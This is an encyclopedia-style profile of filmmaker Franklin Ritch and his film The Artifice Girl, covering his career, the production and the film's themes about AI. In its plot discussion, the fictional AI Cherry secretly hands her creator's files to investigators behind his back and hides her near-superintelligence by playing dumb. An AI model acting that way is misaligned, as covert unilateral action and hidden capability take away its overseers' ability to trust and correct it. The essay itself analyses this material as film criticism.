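# Franklin Ritch, the filmmaker behind The Artifice Girl

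## Who is Franklin Ritch, and what did he make before The Artifice Girl?

Franklin Ritch is an independent filmmaker from Jacksonville, Florida, who writes, directs and edits his own films and sometimes acts in them. His best-known work is *The Artifice Girl*, a 93-minute science fiction drama that premiered in 2022 and came out in the United States in 2023. In it, a programmer called Gareth, played by Ritch, builds Cherry, an AI with the face and voice of a young girl, to catch people who abuse children. Cherry then begins to change, and Kermode (2022) observed in *Mind and matter* that this change is what really complicates things for Gareth and the people he works with.

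Little in Ritch's earlier work points towards that subject. He told the podcast host Meyers, in *Writing A Screenplay In Two Days With Franklin Ritch*, that he had never been all that interested in AI, or even in science fiction. By 2020 he had long been making things cheaply with people he knew. He had made clay animations, short films, stage plays and one odd comedy that runs slightly longer than *The Artifice Girl*.

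### Training

As a small boy, Ritch thought filmmaking was like being an astronaut, something people want to do but don't get to. Then he saw a *Wallace and Gromit* short, a British stop-motion comedy about an inventor and his dog, and realised he could see how it was made. The animator builds a little set, photographs a plasticine figure, moves it slightly and photographs it again. Ritch made films this way through grade school and middle school. He joked to Dower in *THE ARTIFICE GIRL* that this was before he had friends and could film live action.

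Ritch started making live-action shorts in high school. After college he worked at a production company, which he did not name to Meyers, then took odd jobs while he and his team kept making shorts. This brief account comes from Ritch himself, but nothing else on record contradicts it.

Ritch has also acted on stage and directed plays, and the hosts of The Movie Crypt (2023), a podcast on which he was a guest, traced his craft to his stage acting as much as to his short films. But he ranks acting well below his other work. He told Meyers that acting was fun, but that he wanted to take an idea from its conception to the final cut. He described editing as a stage at which he is still working out the structure of the story. He played Gareth mainly because a small budget and the pandemic made it an advantage to have one fewer person on set.

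### The short films

Much of what is known about the next few years comes from one publicity biography. Prime Video's *Franklin Ritch* has the fullest copy, and its wording dates it to 2022. Shorter versions appear in Film School Radio's *The Artifice Girl* and News4Jax's *Chatting with local director about his film ‘The Artifice Girl’* (2023), and the City of Jacksonville's *Mayor’s Advisory Commission on Television, Motion Picture & Commercial Production Announces Newly Appointed Members* repeats phrases from it. Because these pages share a source, their agreement does not independently confirm the details. According to the biography, Ritch has made shorts, web series and features since high school, and a short called *Bedridden* led to a series of others.

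*Bedridden* had its world premiere in September 2018 at Fantastic Fest, a genre film festival in Austin, Texas. According to the festival's press release, which ran in Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Announcing Fantastic Fest’s 2018 Shorts Programming* (2018), the film lasts 12 minutes. A young woman comes home after a night she regrets, and a voice that seems to know everything threatens her until she is too frightened to move. The festival's blurb called this "a potent premise, profound in execution". That praise was promotional, but the festival had also picked the film as one of just over 50 shorts from around the world and chosen to screen it alongside a feature. Peter Kuplowsky, later the executive producer of *The Artifice Girl*, was one of the two people who curated the shorts that year.

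The same part of the programme included a Canadian short about an AI nanny that follows its code exactly, but Ritch did not work on it.

For the other three titles the biography is the only evidence, and no copy of it includes a storyline:

- *Still Life*, at Sleeping Giant Fest in 2019
- *Powerful*, at a festival that appears only as SERFF, also in 2019
- *The 27 Deaths*, at Fantastic Fest in 2021

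*Still Life* could be confused with a Greek student film of the same name, about an old-fashioned painter, which played in Jacksonville that same year. *The 27 Deaths* only partly counts as earlier work, because Ritch had already shot the first part of *The Artifice Girl* by the autumn of 2021.

The biography also mentions a Rising Star Award from Jacksonville's mayor in 2018, which the Jacksonville Film & Television Office (2019) separately confirms. The office lists Ritch among its past Rising Stars and published a photograph of Mayor Lenny Curry with that year's two honourees, Ritch and Mark Kohl. It gives the award to at most two people a year, for early achievement and contributions to local production. Candidates must be under 35 and live in one of five counties in north-east Florida. Because the pool is small, the award is better evidence of Ritch's standing among Jacksonville's film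 people than of how good his films were.

### Teardrop Goodbye and the "debut" label

On 18 November 2019, the Jacksonville Film Festival showed Ritch's film *Teardrop Goodbye with Mandatory Directorial Commentary from Remy Von Trout*. (Some later credits have "by" instead of "from".) In the film, a pretentious filmmaker records a director's commentary, the kind of audio track that used to come with DVDs, for his latest feature. He reveals the shady way the feature was made, then has a breakdown, and the recording turns into a hostage situation. The word "Mandatory" in the title seems to be a joke about the audience being unable to turn the commentary off.

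In late 2019 Ritch was promoting a feature-length film, *Teardrop Goodbye*. The Jacksonville Film Festival's *2019 Film Guide* (2019) gives its running time as 95 minutes and bills it as the "debut feature film" of a local filmmaker. A Podchaser listing for a podcast interview that Ritch gave to promote the screening at the San Marco Theater describes it the same way. The festival showed the film out of competition, as a special presentation after the main weekend.

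By 2022, *The Artifice Girl* was being called Ritch's first feature instead. The publicity biography uses the word "debut", most reviewers and interviewers followed, and Ritch talked the same way. He told McCormack (2023), in *Filmmaker Interview*, that he and his colleagues were "first-time filmmakers who had never done a feature before", which he gave as the reason they shot part of the film first as a sample for producers. Before the Montreal premiere, he told Kermode that it was his first premiere for a feature.

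*Teardrop Goodbye* is long enough to count as a feature, although Dower's article calls it a short in a bracket after the actor David Girard's name. Film School Radio printed almost the same cast list with the same bracket, which suggests that both took it from the press notes for *The Artifice Girl*. A festival that had to fit the film into a schedule is more likely to have its length right. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which runs the Oscars, counts anything over 40 minutes as a feature. *Teardrop Goodbye* is more than twice that length and two minutes longer than *The Artifice Girl*.

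By running time, *The Artifice Girl* is Ritch's second feature. It is still fair to call it his debut in the looser sense often used in the film business, since it was his first feature with outside producers and a distributor. Ritch came close to this sense when he described it to Meyers as "sort of our first big feature project". His remark to McCormack is harder to reconcile with the festival's guide, and he does not seem to have explained it. Perhaps he thinks of the earlier film as an experiment or a long joke among friends.

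Ritch had already made a 95-minute feature about a man talking himself into a crisis when critics praised The Artifice Girl as a debut. MovieMaker's reviewer thought it especially impressive for a first feature, and J Hurtado of ScreenAnarchy, in a line that Film School Radio reprinted, found it "absolutely astonishing" that it was a debut. The earlier film doesn't undercut their praise for The Artifice Girl itself, but it looks like useful practice for 93 minutes of people arguing in rooms. It also fits what Ritch told Kermode about having roots in dark comedy, which he hoped to get back to.

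### The Jacksonville group

Ritch made *The Artifice Girl* mostly with people he had worked with for years. The longest of these partnerships is with his cinematographer, Britt McTammany, an Emmy winner according to the biography. By 2023 the two had worked together for more than ten years, and Ritch told McCormack that the film would look terrible without McTammany. He also trusted McTammany to handle the camera while he acted.

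David Girard, who plays the agent Amos, is the closest Ritch has to a regular cast member. Ritch has said he will have a role for Girard in every film he makes, and Girard is also credited on *Teardrop Goodbye*, which shows that Ritch meant it.

Ritch knew Sinda Nichols, who plays Amos's colleague Deena, from the theatre. They had acted together several times, most recently in Aaron Posner's *Stupid Fucking Bird*, a reworking of Chekhov's *The Seagull*, in which Nichols played his mother. Ritch told Kermode that the play gave them a lot of intense scenes together, so they already trusted each other as actors. That trust was useful for the film's first act, in which Deena and Amos interrogate Gareth.

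Ritch met Tatum Matthews, who plays Cherry, in about 2018, when he was directing *Wait Until Dark*, a stage thriller about a blind woman and the criminals who want something in her flat. Matthews auditioned for the child's part with a monologue that had everyone in the room in tears. She got the part, and Ritch decided to keep her in mind if he ever needed a child actor again. He cast her in some of his shorts, and in Rue Morgue's *Writer/Director Franklin Ritch Discusses The Premiere Of His Film “The Artifice Girl”* he said he knew she would be Cherry when he started writing. He half claimed to Dower that he had discovered her, then took it back because she was getting work elsewhere before the film. First Coast News reported that Matthews received the Rising Star Award in 2023, five years after Ritch won it.

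These are promotional interviews, where directors tend to praise their casts, but the overlapping credits support what Ritch says. The stage work may also have influenced his films. *Wait Until Dark* and *Bedridden* both set a frightened woman against a threat at close quarters, and *Teardrop Goodbye* develops from a man recording a voice track. Judging only by the synopses, Ritch was already drawn to stories that need few actors and little space well before the pandemic left him with few other options.

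### Staying in Florida

Jacksonville had many film studios in the early 1900s, before the industry settled in Hollywood. The 2019 festival showed a student documentary about one of them, Norman Studios, and closed with a night of local shorts that the organisers hoped would "rebirth the Jacksonville film industry".

When Meyers asked why he had not gone to Los Angeles, Ritch said that he was born and raised in Jacksonville, had no plans to leave, and did not know that there was anything for him in Los Angeles at the moment. The reason he put first was that his cinematographer and cast live in Jacksonville, and he said he has no real reason to go "unless we all move together". He also thinks an independent film can now be made more or less anywhere and reach a streaming service from anywhere, and Atlanta is not a long drive if he needs a big set or a particular location.

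He also has his own production label there, Last Resort Ideas, through which he was a producer on *The Artifice Girl*, and a YouTube channel under the same name. The Florida Writers Association's *Franklin Ritch* advertises his two-hour workshop for writers, which runs from the first idea for a film through structure and formatting to adaptation. Mayor Donna Deegan later appointed him to the commission that assists the city's film office.

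His case for staying in Jacksonville is convincing on crew and actors but weaker on money. The city could supply nearly everyone he needed on set, but he told McCormack that he had hardly any connection to the film industry when he began looking for backers for *The Artifice Girl*. He had one real contact, Kuplowsky, thanks to a 12-minute film he had taken to Texas.

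## How did he write and make The Artifice Girl?

Ritch got the idea for *The Artifice Girl* from articles he had read over several years about people using technology to catch online predators. In *Writer/Director Franklin Ritch On His Fascinating And Haunting THE ARTIFICE GIRL*, he told Gingold that one organisation had made a computer-generated child and used motion tracking to control her movements on livestreams, and that others were sending AI chatbots into chatrooms. Ritch thought this was a wonderful use of technology, and he was most curious about the developers and what they said to each other in private.

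He kept thinking about how hard the work is on the people who do it, because they can't help feeling for the victims. He told Kermode that letting an AI look at the material instead seemed "genius" until he wondered at what point the AI would be clever enough to suffer trauma of its own. He has told nearly every interviewer that he only wanted to write the story once he saw a parallel between the early growth of AI and childhood trauma.

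### The real avatar

Ritch doesn't seem to have named the organisation in public. The most likely candidate is the Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, which in 2013 unveiled a computer-generated ten-year-old Filipina girl called Sweetie. Wallis and King (2013) report in *Online sex tourism* that she drew in over 1,000 men from 71 countries. According to Terre des Hommes' *Webcam Child Sex Tourism*, the charity's researchers identified them in less than two and a half months and gave the police the video footage. Silicon Republic's *Terre des Hommes creates virtual 10-year-old girl* (2013) describes a team in a Dutch warehouse controlling Sweetie's every movement, which is very close to the puppet Ritch remembered.

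It is less clear whose chatbots Ritch had read about. Corrales (2015), in *Sweet protection*, reported that Terre des Hommes had just added a chat robot to the project, whereas Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016) reports that 15 chatbots were already at work in 2013. But Ritch told Kermode that the chatbots were "in a separate part of the world" from the avatars, so he probably had another group in mind. It is fairly safe to infer that Sweetie was the avatar, but little more than a guess that her makers also ran those chatbots. Cherry combines the two, with a face that works on a live video call and software that can hold the conversation without a human operator.

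Sweetie's makers faced the kind of awkward questions Ritch was imagining. Legal experts at Leiden and Tilburg studied whether a man commits a crime if the child he approaches online doesn't exist, and concluded that it depends on the country.

### Writing it

At first Ritch thought the story was too big for him. He told McCormack that a program that hunts predators seemed to need a globe-trotting film. It was also the spring of 2020, so he shelved the idea for a few weeks. He then asked himself whether he could tell the story in one place with a handful of actors. An interrogation made this possible because Gareth has to explain his program to agents who know nothing about it, and the audience learns along with them.

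He also wanted to know what would happen 50 years later. Since he wasn't going to get several seasons of television, he chose a few key moments in the program's development and showed each in a real-time scene. He settled on the three acts very early. In Moveable Fest's *Franklin Ritch on Getting at Something Real in “The Artifice Girl”*, he compared the structure to that of *Steve Jobs*, the 2015 film about Apple's co-founder set around three product launches.

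He stopped writing after a page or two because he didn't know how programmers talk, and then spent about two weeks on research. He took one or "several" online courses in machine learning, depending on the interview, but he has put more weight on his conversations with people who build AI or track predators for a living. The trackers gave him a sense of how the job wears on them, and how they also have to treat it as a nine-to-five and keep it separate from the rest of their lives. He also watched police interrogation tapes. He told Dower that the interrogators give away tiny bits of information and ask many questions they already know the answers to. The agents do much the same to Gareth in Act One.

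Then, one morning, he started writing. He told Meyers that he stayed in bed in his pyjamas, in total darkness, living on food deliveries, and had a first draft about 48 hours later. He wrote it mostly in order. If he came to a good payoff in Act Three, he could see how to set it up earlier. He joked that the script seemed to be writing itself, as if a future AI were pulling the strings, and mentioned Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. He doesn't usually write this fast, and some of his later scripts have taken months.

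Ritch typed the draft in two days, after he had worked out the structure and done his research. He then sent it to a small group of people he trusted not to flatter him, held a virtual reading with actor friends, and had people who knew the subject correct his vocabulary. He told McCormack that an actual programmer could probably find plenty of flaws in the result.

His lack of interest in AI before 2020 is easy to believe, since he had to stop on page two and take a course. His comments about science fiction need some qualification. He told Rue Morgue that he hadn't come across *Star Trek: The Next Generation* until someone introduced him to it during the filming of Act One. But in the same interview he called *Metropolis*, the 1927 silent film with a famous robot, one of his favourites, and said he had put many references to it in his own film. He seems to have enjoyed science fiction for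 years without wanting to write any.

### Act One and the money

The cast began rehearsing on Zoom at the end of spring 2020. Ritch told McCormack that they met for an hour three times a week, but told Rue Morgue that they met "weekly or sometimes biweekly". Everyone was short of company, so the rehearsals didn't feel like a chore. They worked through all three acts before filming began, so on set they knew the dialogue well enough to concentrate on movement and the finer points of performance.

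Ritch had realised that he and his team could shoot all of Act One for practically nothing, and they did so in five days. They then edited it, corrected the colour and mixed the sound until it looked like the opening of a finished film. This was his proof of concept, a sample to persuade producers to pay for the rest. Many filmmakers shoot a single scene or a few shots for this purpose, but Ritch wanted to make it "a no-brainer decision for a producer". The plan was also sensible because everything he shot could go into the finished film, and if no producer had come forward, he would still have had a self-contained piece about 40 minutes long.

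Ritch sent the script to Peter Kuplowsky, the programmer he knew from Fantastic Fest. Kuplowsky promised to get it to the right people and became the executive producer. He introduced Ritch to Aaron B. Koontz and Ashleigh Snead of Paper Street Pictures, a company Ritch had never heard of. One phone call convinced him. He told Meyers that producers tend to want changes, but Koontz and Snead didn't.

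Ritch's accounts differ slightly on how much he had shot by then. He told McCormack that he used Act One to raise the money for the other two acts, but he told Kermode that he had shot half the film when Paper Street saw it. He was probably rounding up, since 40 minutes is a bit over two-fifths of the running time.

Neither Ritch nor his producers seem to have published a budget. The best evidence is that Film Independent (2023) nominated *The Artifice Girl* for its John Cassavetes Award, which is only open to features made for under $1,000,000. The real figure could be far below that, especially as Act One cost so little.

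### Acts Two and Three

The team shot Act Two about six months after Act One, and Act Three about six months after that. According to The Movie Crypt, the whole production took a year and a half. That fits if the figure includes the preparation in 2020, or if the gaps were a little longer than Ritch remembers.

Ritch changed very little in the script between shoots. The breaks gave him more time to prepare, and he thinks they also help the audience feel time passing, because everyone involved had grown up a bit, and he had a beard by Act Two. The delay must have been less convenient for filming Cherry, who stays the same age while the people around her get old, since Matthews was about 11 and children that age change quickly. The rooms change as well, from a dim, bare interrogation room to brighter, more open spaces. Ritch told Kermode that with so few locations he needed an obvious transformation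 to move the story into the future and to reflect how far Cherry had come from being a server in an empty room.

Lance Henriksen, who plays Gareth as an old man, joined only after Act Two. He had always been the first choice. He looks enough like Ritch, and he had a history with the subject, having played Bishop, the android in *Aliens* (1986). Ritch also felt that recent films had wasted him on cameos and gruff old men. But Ritch told Dower that the production had no clout, and he had no reason to expect Henriksen to accept. Paper Street got the script to Henriksen, who read it and agreed.

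Act Three is almost entirely a conversation between Henriksen and Matthews. To prepare, Henriksen asked Ritch to tell him about particular moments in Gareth's life, because he believes such moments drive what people do later. They had dinner together every night of the shoot. In Cinema Scholars' *An Interview With The Legendary Lance Henriksen!*, Henriksen, who had only three years of grammar school, recalled deciding that he couldn't compete with Ritch intellectually and had better make him laugh. He thought the performances were so good because the others had rehearsed the film like a play, a point he repeated in Bleeding Cool's *The Artifice Girl Star Lance Henriksen on Sci-Fi Cautionary Tale*.

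While Ritch was still finishing the edit of The Artifice Girl, Henriksen praised it in an interview with the horror site PopHorror about a different film. His nickname for Matthews was "Muhammad Ali", after the way Ali turned his fist at the last second to make a punch land harder.

### Keeping one room interesting

Playing Gareth himself saved money and kept the set small, and Ritch told Gingold that it also let him guide the scenes while acting in them. He could do both because he and McTammany had planned every shot beforehand, but he told Moveable Fest that he might never take such a large role in his own work again.

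Ritch planned his shots knowing that he would edit the film himself. Directors normally shoot coverage, filming a scene from more angles than they need so they can choose between them later. Ritch shot as little coverage as he could, with one camera, and tried not to keep returning to the same views. He wanted a cut from a medium shot to a close-up to mean something, even if the audience didn't consciously notice. This approach is economical but risky, because there is less to fall back on if a scene doesn't come together. The rehearsals must have reduced that risk. He could never have afforded a professional editor, but he would still love to see what one would have made of the film.

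A related problem was how much Ritch had to explain in the first half hour of the script. His rule was to introduce a new mystery every time he revealed a secret, and he kept this up for about an hour. For instance, when the agents learn that the girl in Gareth's files isn't a real child, they still have to find out what he has built and why. MovieMaker's reviewer noted that Ritch used a lot of exposition and very little action, which screenwriters are always told not to do, but still found the film almost impossible to stop watching.

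For much of the film Cherry is a face on a screen. Ritch put Matthews on a small white set next door and ran an HDMI cable from her camera to the television, so that she and the other actors could talk in real time. (He has said both that the cable went through the wall and that it went through the ceiling.) Filming her separately and adding her to the screen afterwards would have been the cheap, obvious approach, but the other actors would have been talking to a blank television. Matthews couldn't see the other actors, and she told Gingold, in *Tatum Matthews On Playing THE ARTIFICE GIRL*, that she worked from their voices and pictured their expressions. Ritch has said that one or two shots may have needed compositing and that he altered her image a little afterwards, but the audience is essentially watching a live performance.

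He also decided early on not to use a deepfake or a computer-generated Cherry. He told the magazine Starburst that Amos can't tell her from a real child, and that he wanted the audience to be in the same position.

That left Matthews to suggest a machine through her acting. She and Ritch worked out successive versions of Cherry. For the early ones, she typed her lines into an app that read them back in the voice of Alexa, Amazon's virtual assistant, and copied the unnatural sound. She sat very upright and controlled her blinking. When Ritch wondered on set whether Cherry should blink at all, Matthews had already looked it up. For the later part of the film, he told her to forget about being an AI and to be almost confused when something reminded her that she wasn't human.

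Ritch says he can take no credit for Matthews's performance, and told Kermode that she did all the research on her own initiative. But when Gingold asked whether she had read up on AI, Matthews answered "Not a ton", and said that meeting Ritch to go over the long words had helped. She did work hard at learning chess for one scene, then found that he had choreographed the whole game.

Ritch doesn't think he would have made the same film in normal times. He told Rue Morgue that with more freedom, he might have ended up with too many characters and with sequences the story didn't need. He and Snead later joined a SXSW panel on this theme, *DIY Sci-Fi* (2023), with the makers of *Monolith*, another low-budget film.

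### A child actor and a film about abuse

Matthews recalled in *Tatum Matthews (The Artifice Girl)* (2023) that Ritch suggested the role to her while he was still writing it. Before bringing her into the project, he discussed the subject matter with her and her mother. He told Rue Morgue that she needed to understand enough to play the part, but "didn't need to know what 11-year-olds don't need to know yet". She didn't research anything that could have harmed a child her age, and they never discussed the script's disturbing material in depth, because the role didn't require it.

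Her account broadly agrees with his, though she sounds less sheltered in it. She told Gingold that she was "pretty aware of most of it", and that such a heavy project would have been a lot harder if she hadn't known the cast and crew so well. The safeguards she and Ritch describe were informal, and depended on her mother's involvement and her trust in people she had worked with before. Neither mentions a specialist adviser.

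It helped that the script contains no scenes of abuse for her to act in. Ritch believed that even depicting abuse risked romanticising it. He also ruled out anything in the style of *To Catch a Predator*, the American television series that filmed men arriving to meet what they thought was a child. In his film the crimes give the characters a shared goal, which leaves them free to argue about how to pursue it. He decided early on against flashbacks and montages because he wanted the audience to stay in the room like a fly on the wall. He says he never considered shooting any of the backstory.

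## What does the film say about AI, and what does Ritch think?

Ritch keeps the film inside the room, so the audience learns about Cherry almost entirely from people arguing over what to do with her. The arguments get more difficult with each act because Cherry becomes harder to dismiss. The account below reveals the ending.

In a short prologue, Deena is alone, using Siri on her phone to send messages and set up appointments. According to The Cinemaholic's *The Artifice Girl Ending Explained*, she then asks Siri how she can know whether she is doing the right thing. She is asking a machine a moral question before she learns that Cherry is also a machine.

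### Is Cherry a tool?

Ritch calls Act One "The Clearwater Kid". Deena and Amos work for ICWL, a humanitarian organisation with a section that hunts online predators, and Gareth has apparently come to see them about a grant. They ask him about his job in visual effects, where he recreated a dead actor for a *Star Wars* film, and then about the pictures of a young girl on his hard drive. He has contributed to nearly 200 arrests. The agents admire that, but they could still arrest him for using a child as bait, so he has to tell them that the girl is not a real child.

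Gareth explains that he controlled Cherry's movements himself for the first three years. Then he taught her to hold a conversation, and she began to improve without him. He insists that she is a program and feels nothing. Ritch told Kermode that the more Gareth says this, "the more the audience wants to prove him wrong". Ritch expected the audience to resist Gareth's view that Cherry is a tool, so the film isn't a neutral test of it.

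Gareth's view is harder to defend by the end of the act. Cherry tells him that she gave his hard drive to ICWL because she had worked out that the investigation would end with the agents helping him. Kinolab's *The Artifice Girl (2023)*, a page in a database of film clips, describes this as an executive decision that she made behind his back. An ordinary tool wouldn't report its owner to investigators, but a program with a fixed goal and a talent for planning might do it without feeling anything. The leak is therefore good evidence that Cherry makes plans, but not that she has experiences. Amos is more interested in what she might experience, and he wants to know how she feels about the work.

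### Can she refuse a body?

Act Two, "Singularity & Sockeye", takes place 15 years later. ICWL now has a Cherry Team, which wants to work with the company Princeton Dynamics to put Cherry into a physical body, a step the team calls the Merger. When Gareth suggests having Cherry search everyone's emails to find out who voted against it, Amos admits that he did. High On Films' *The Artifice Girl (2023) Movie Ending, Explained* recounts that Amos has noticed Cherry making art and reading poetry. He can't send what looks to him like a child out to face the people she hunts, and he wants someone to ask her first.

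Gareth replies, "No feeling, no need for consent." Father Son Holy Gore's *THE ARTIFICE GIRL* (2022), a blog essay on the film's ethics, applies that rule to people who are drunk, unconscious or in a coma, and the rule plainly gives the wrong answer. This is a good objection to the rule as Gareth words it, but it doesn't settle Cherry's case, because a person in a coma has had feelings and may have them again, and if Gareth is right, Cherry never has. Amos makes a better point when he suggests that Gareth won't ask Cherry because he is afraid she'll refuse. Deena, who was furious about the vote, comes to agree at least partly with Amos, and points out that children once had no rights either.

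So they ask, and Cherry gives the stock answer that an AI has no feelings. Amos then beats Gareth up. One of Cherry's objectives is to protect the people who run her, so she stops pretending and admits that she is close to superintelligence, meaning an intelligence well beyond any human's. She also says that she doesn't want the body, because it might make her more human and expose her to fear and abuse. "Human nature isn't something I aspire to," she says, in a line Johnston quotes in *The Artifice Girl Finally Gives Us a Non-Alarmist AI Story*. The team drops the plan.

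The scene shows that Cherry can refuse, but Amos uses a strange method to find out what she wants: he gets her to talk by hurting someone she has to protect. She has also been hiding her abilities, and the critic Thomas Puhr lists among the film's questions what happens if an AI "plays dumb" to avoid scaring people. An AI that can do that can presumably also pretend to be hurt, and Gareth built Cherry to pass for a child in front of strangers. Still, the team is probably right to take her at her word. If she is telling the truth about being afraid of having a body, forcing one on her would be worse than losing a better way of catching predators.

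Deena is dying, and before she leaves she urges Cherry to find out what makes her happy.

### Can her makers bind her for decades?

Act Three, "Caro-Kann", is named after a chess opening and set several decades later. Gareth, now old and in a wheelchair, collects Amos's ashes and brings them to the house where Cherry lives in a child's body.

It is unclear how Cherry got the body, since she had turned it down. The Cinemaholic says only that it happened "at some point". High On Films holds Gareth responsible, despite Amos and Deena's efforts. Neither describes Cherry agreeing to it. She had decades to change her mind, but if Gareth overruled her, that was worse than anything he does on screen, and Ritch skips over it between two acts.

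Cherry cooks for Gareth and they play chess. She tells him she has taught herself to dance, and he grumbles that hobbies distract from her primary objective. He gets angry when he realises she has been going easy on him at chess. Then she brings up a girl called Maria. In Act One Gareth had sworn that he built Cherry's face from the skull up and based it on nobody, but she has found a picture of Maria in a newly digitised federal archive, and their faces are the same. Maria and Gareth were held captive together as children at a place called Clearwater. Her optimism kept him going, and they used to talk about escaping and becoming secret agents who caught predators. When the kidnappers heard that the FBI was coming, they started shooting the children, and Maria saved Gareth's life but died.

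Gareth gave Cherry a dead girl's face and ambition. She tells him, "I'm stuck with your trauma." Ready Steady Cut's *The Artifice Girl Ending Explained* (2023) describes a screaming match in which she says that understanding human emotion has burdened her with pain and sadness.

Cherry objects that she didn't choose her objective and can't give it up, though nobody in the film thinks the objective is bad. Human children don't choose what their parents teach them either, but they can usually reject it later, and Cherry has had no such chance in about 50 years. Gareth could have pointed out that in Act Two she called her work incredibly rewarding, but that would be weak evidence that she would have chosen it herself, because a programmer who can give an AI a goal can perhaps also make it enjoy pursuing that goal. Her misery in Act Three is harder to explain as programming, because Gareth had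 no reason to build it in.

### The patch

Gareth has brought a software patch he prepared in case Cherry ever needed it, and he asks her to trust him and accept it. Then he types in his administrator's code and erases her primary objective. The code is the ISBN of *The Metamorphosis*, Franz Kafka's story about a man who wakes up as an insect. In the last scene she unplugs her cables and dances to a record. A third urn on the mantelpiece shows that Gareth has died too.

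Father Son Holy Gore takes this as Gareth giving back the autonomy Cherry should have had from the beginning, which is the natural reading and how the scene plays. A less comfortable reading, which is an interpretation and not something Ritch has said, is that the patch is one more change Gareth makes to Cherry's mind. He wrote it without her, only he has the code, and he asks her to take it on trust. On this reading, he has edited the Cherry who dances at the end just as he edited the one who hunted predators.

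Gareth probably does the best thing open to him. Cherry has just told him that she wants to know her life is her own, so he is doing roughly what she asked. He removes her objective without giving her a new one, and she was already dancing before the patch, so he can't have programmed her to like it. By this point he can't avoid making a decision about her mind, because leaving the objective in place would also be a decision. But he could have removed it decades earlier, and if he had died a week before the visit, she might have kept it for good.

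The other Cherrys are a bigger difficulty. By Act Three, many units are catching predators around the world, and High On Films assumes that they continue after the patch. Ritch doesn't settle what kind of minds they have, if any. If each has a mind like hers, Gareth has freed one and left the rest at work. If they all share one mind, the patch may have stopped the work altogether, and children will be harmed as a result. If the others are simple programs that feel nothing, the ending is as happy as it looks.

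### Ritch's own views

Ritch gave his interviews in two batches, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He spoke to Kermode, Gingold and Rue Morgue around the Montreal premiere in July 2022, although the last two didn't publish until spring 2023. He spoke to Starburst, Dower, Meyers and McCormack around the American release in spring 2023.

By 2022, Ritch had his main idea, which he described to Kermode: children reflect the people who raise them, "and the same goes for AI". They had been discussing programs that pick up prejudice online, and Ritch said he had wanted to try the opposite case, an AI raised by people whose one priority was to save children. In the film, the AI still absorbs Gareth's trauma. Ritch conceded that a real AI might never be able to suffer trauma, but he thought the hypothetical was worth a story.

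That summer he also told Gingold that the film was a cautionary tale more about how people treat technology than about the technology itself. He thinks people should practise compassion towards any intelligence, artificial or not, to get into the right habits. Then, "if AI ever surpasses humans", they will be able to empathise with it and raise it as they should be raising their children.

By the following spring AI was in the news every day, and interviewers asked Ritch for predictions, which he mostly declined to give. When Meyers asked whether the world was heading for something like *The Matrix*, he said he had no clue, then added "Probably." He said he hadn't made up his mind about where AI was going, and that both the people thrilled by it and the people terrified of it had a point. He told Starburst that Cherry wasn't supposed to represent the future of AI, "just this one AI in this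 one particular story".

Ritch became blunter about motives in 2023. The year before, he had talked about upbringing and trauma, but now he told four interviewers that an AI built for capitalistic purposes would behave accordingly. He told Starburst that he disagreed with films like *The Terminator*, where AI seems bound to be evil, and would rather people saw AI as a child than as a bogeyman, since a child can grow up to be whatever it is raised to be. He also began to talk about a line, telling Dower that people were going to cross it and not realise until long afterwards.

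Ritch also came to expect all this sooner. He had been avoiding forecasts, but in SlashFilm's *The Artifice Girl Is The Only Movie Asking The Right Questions*, an interview given during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, he said that some of what he had imagined now seemed only months away. He also admitted that he hadn't foreseen what AI would do to artists and their jobs. A year earlier, when Rue Morgue's interviewer mentioned a friend whose AI music was putting other musicians out of work, Ritch had called AI-generated art "intriguing and fascinating" and wasn't sure that it made human art any less important. In 2023 he still thought the idea of AI as a reflection of its makers would last, and his advice about compassion hadn't changed.

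Ritch told Starburst that he wanted every school of thought in the dialogue, including ones he rejected, and that he often disagreed with Gareth, although he finds some validity in every view. He is probably harder on Gareth than most viewers are. When Dower called Gareth the lead, Ritch answered that Gareth is really the antagonist, because in every sequence somebody wants something and he is in the way. That fits the plot well, since the agents want the truth, Amos wants Cherry to have a say, and Cherry wants her own life.

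Ritch told McCormack that he disliked Gareth, and hoped the audience would drift away from him until they saw at the end that he had been the antagonist all along. But he doesn't think Gareth set out to hurt anyone. "No parent ever does," he told Starburst. He thinks Gareth refused to recover from what had happened to him because he was afraid of losing his drive to catch criminals, and Cherry inherited the result. Ritch told Kermode that he had put a lot of his own negative qualities into the part.

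### Do his two main claims hold up?

Gareth is a problem for the claim that AI reflects its makers. In the simple version Ritch gave Starburst, an AI built for selfish purposes will serve them, and one built with good intentions is good. But Gareth meant well and did harm, so Ritch added, laughing, that developers should be careful not to put their own trauma into the AI by accident. This makes the claim more realistic but much weaker, because almost any outcome fits if an AI can also reflect what its maker passed on unknowingly. Gareth also admits that he doesn't know how he created Cherry. Mobarak (2022), reviewing the film at its premiere, thought this its smartest line, since inventions often happen by accident and nobody can predict everything that follows from them. If so, a maker's character is only part of the explanation. SlashFilm supports Ritch with the example of a chatbot that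 Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it turned bigoted in less than 24 hours, but the chatbot had been talking to strangers on the internet. That case better fits what Ritch told Kermode in 2022, that an AI on a website full of hateful people will probably reflect them. By that account, an AI reflects everyone it learns from, including but not limited to its makers.

His case for compassion is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether any AI can feel yet. He told Meyers that he liked the idea of saying please and thank you to Siri and Alexa, mainly as practice for a day when they might have feelings. If nobody will notice when AIs begin to feel, it makes sense to start early, and being polite takes little effort. But compassion can also require hard choices. Letting Cherry stop work may leave some children unprotected, and a habit of politeness won't tell Gareth how to weigh them against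 her. Compassion can also be misdirected. Cherry traps men because they respond to a convincing imitation of a child, and a less scrupulous developer could use the same imitation to exploit kind people. Ritch usually asks for thoughtfulness along with compassion, and in practice that would have to include some suspicion.

### What critics made of the ideas

The favourable reviewers liked the film for blaming people, not machines. Johnston, writing for Inverse, was tired of stories in which AI takes over the world, and pointed out that Cherry mostly wants to make Gareth proud. Johnston praised Act Two as a masterful one-act play about whether the team can, and should, get Cherry's consent, and excused Ritch from explaining how Cherry became so advanced because the characters simply accept it. That seems fair for a drama about obligations, though it means viewers will learn very little about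 how a real AI might come to have feelings.

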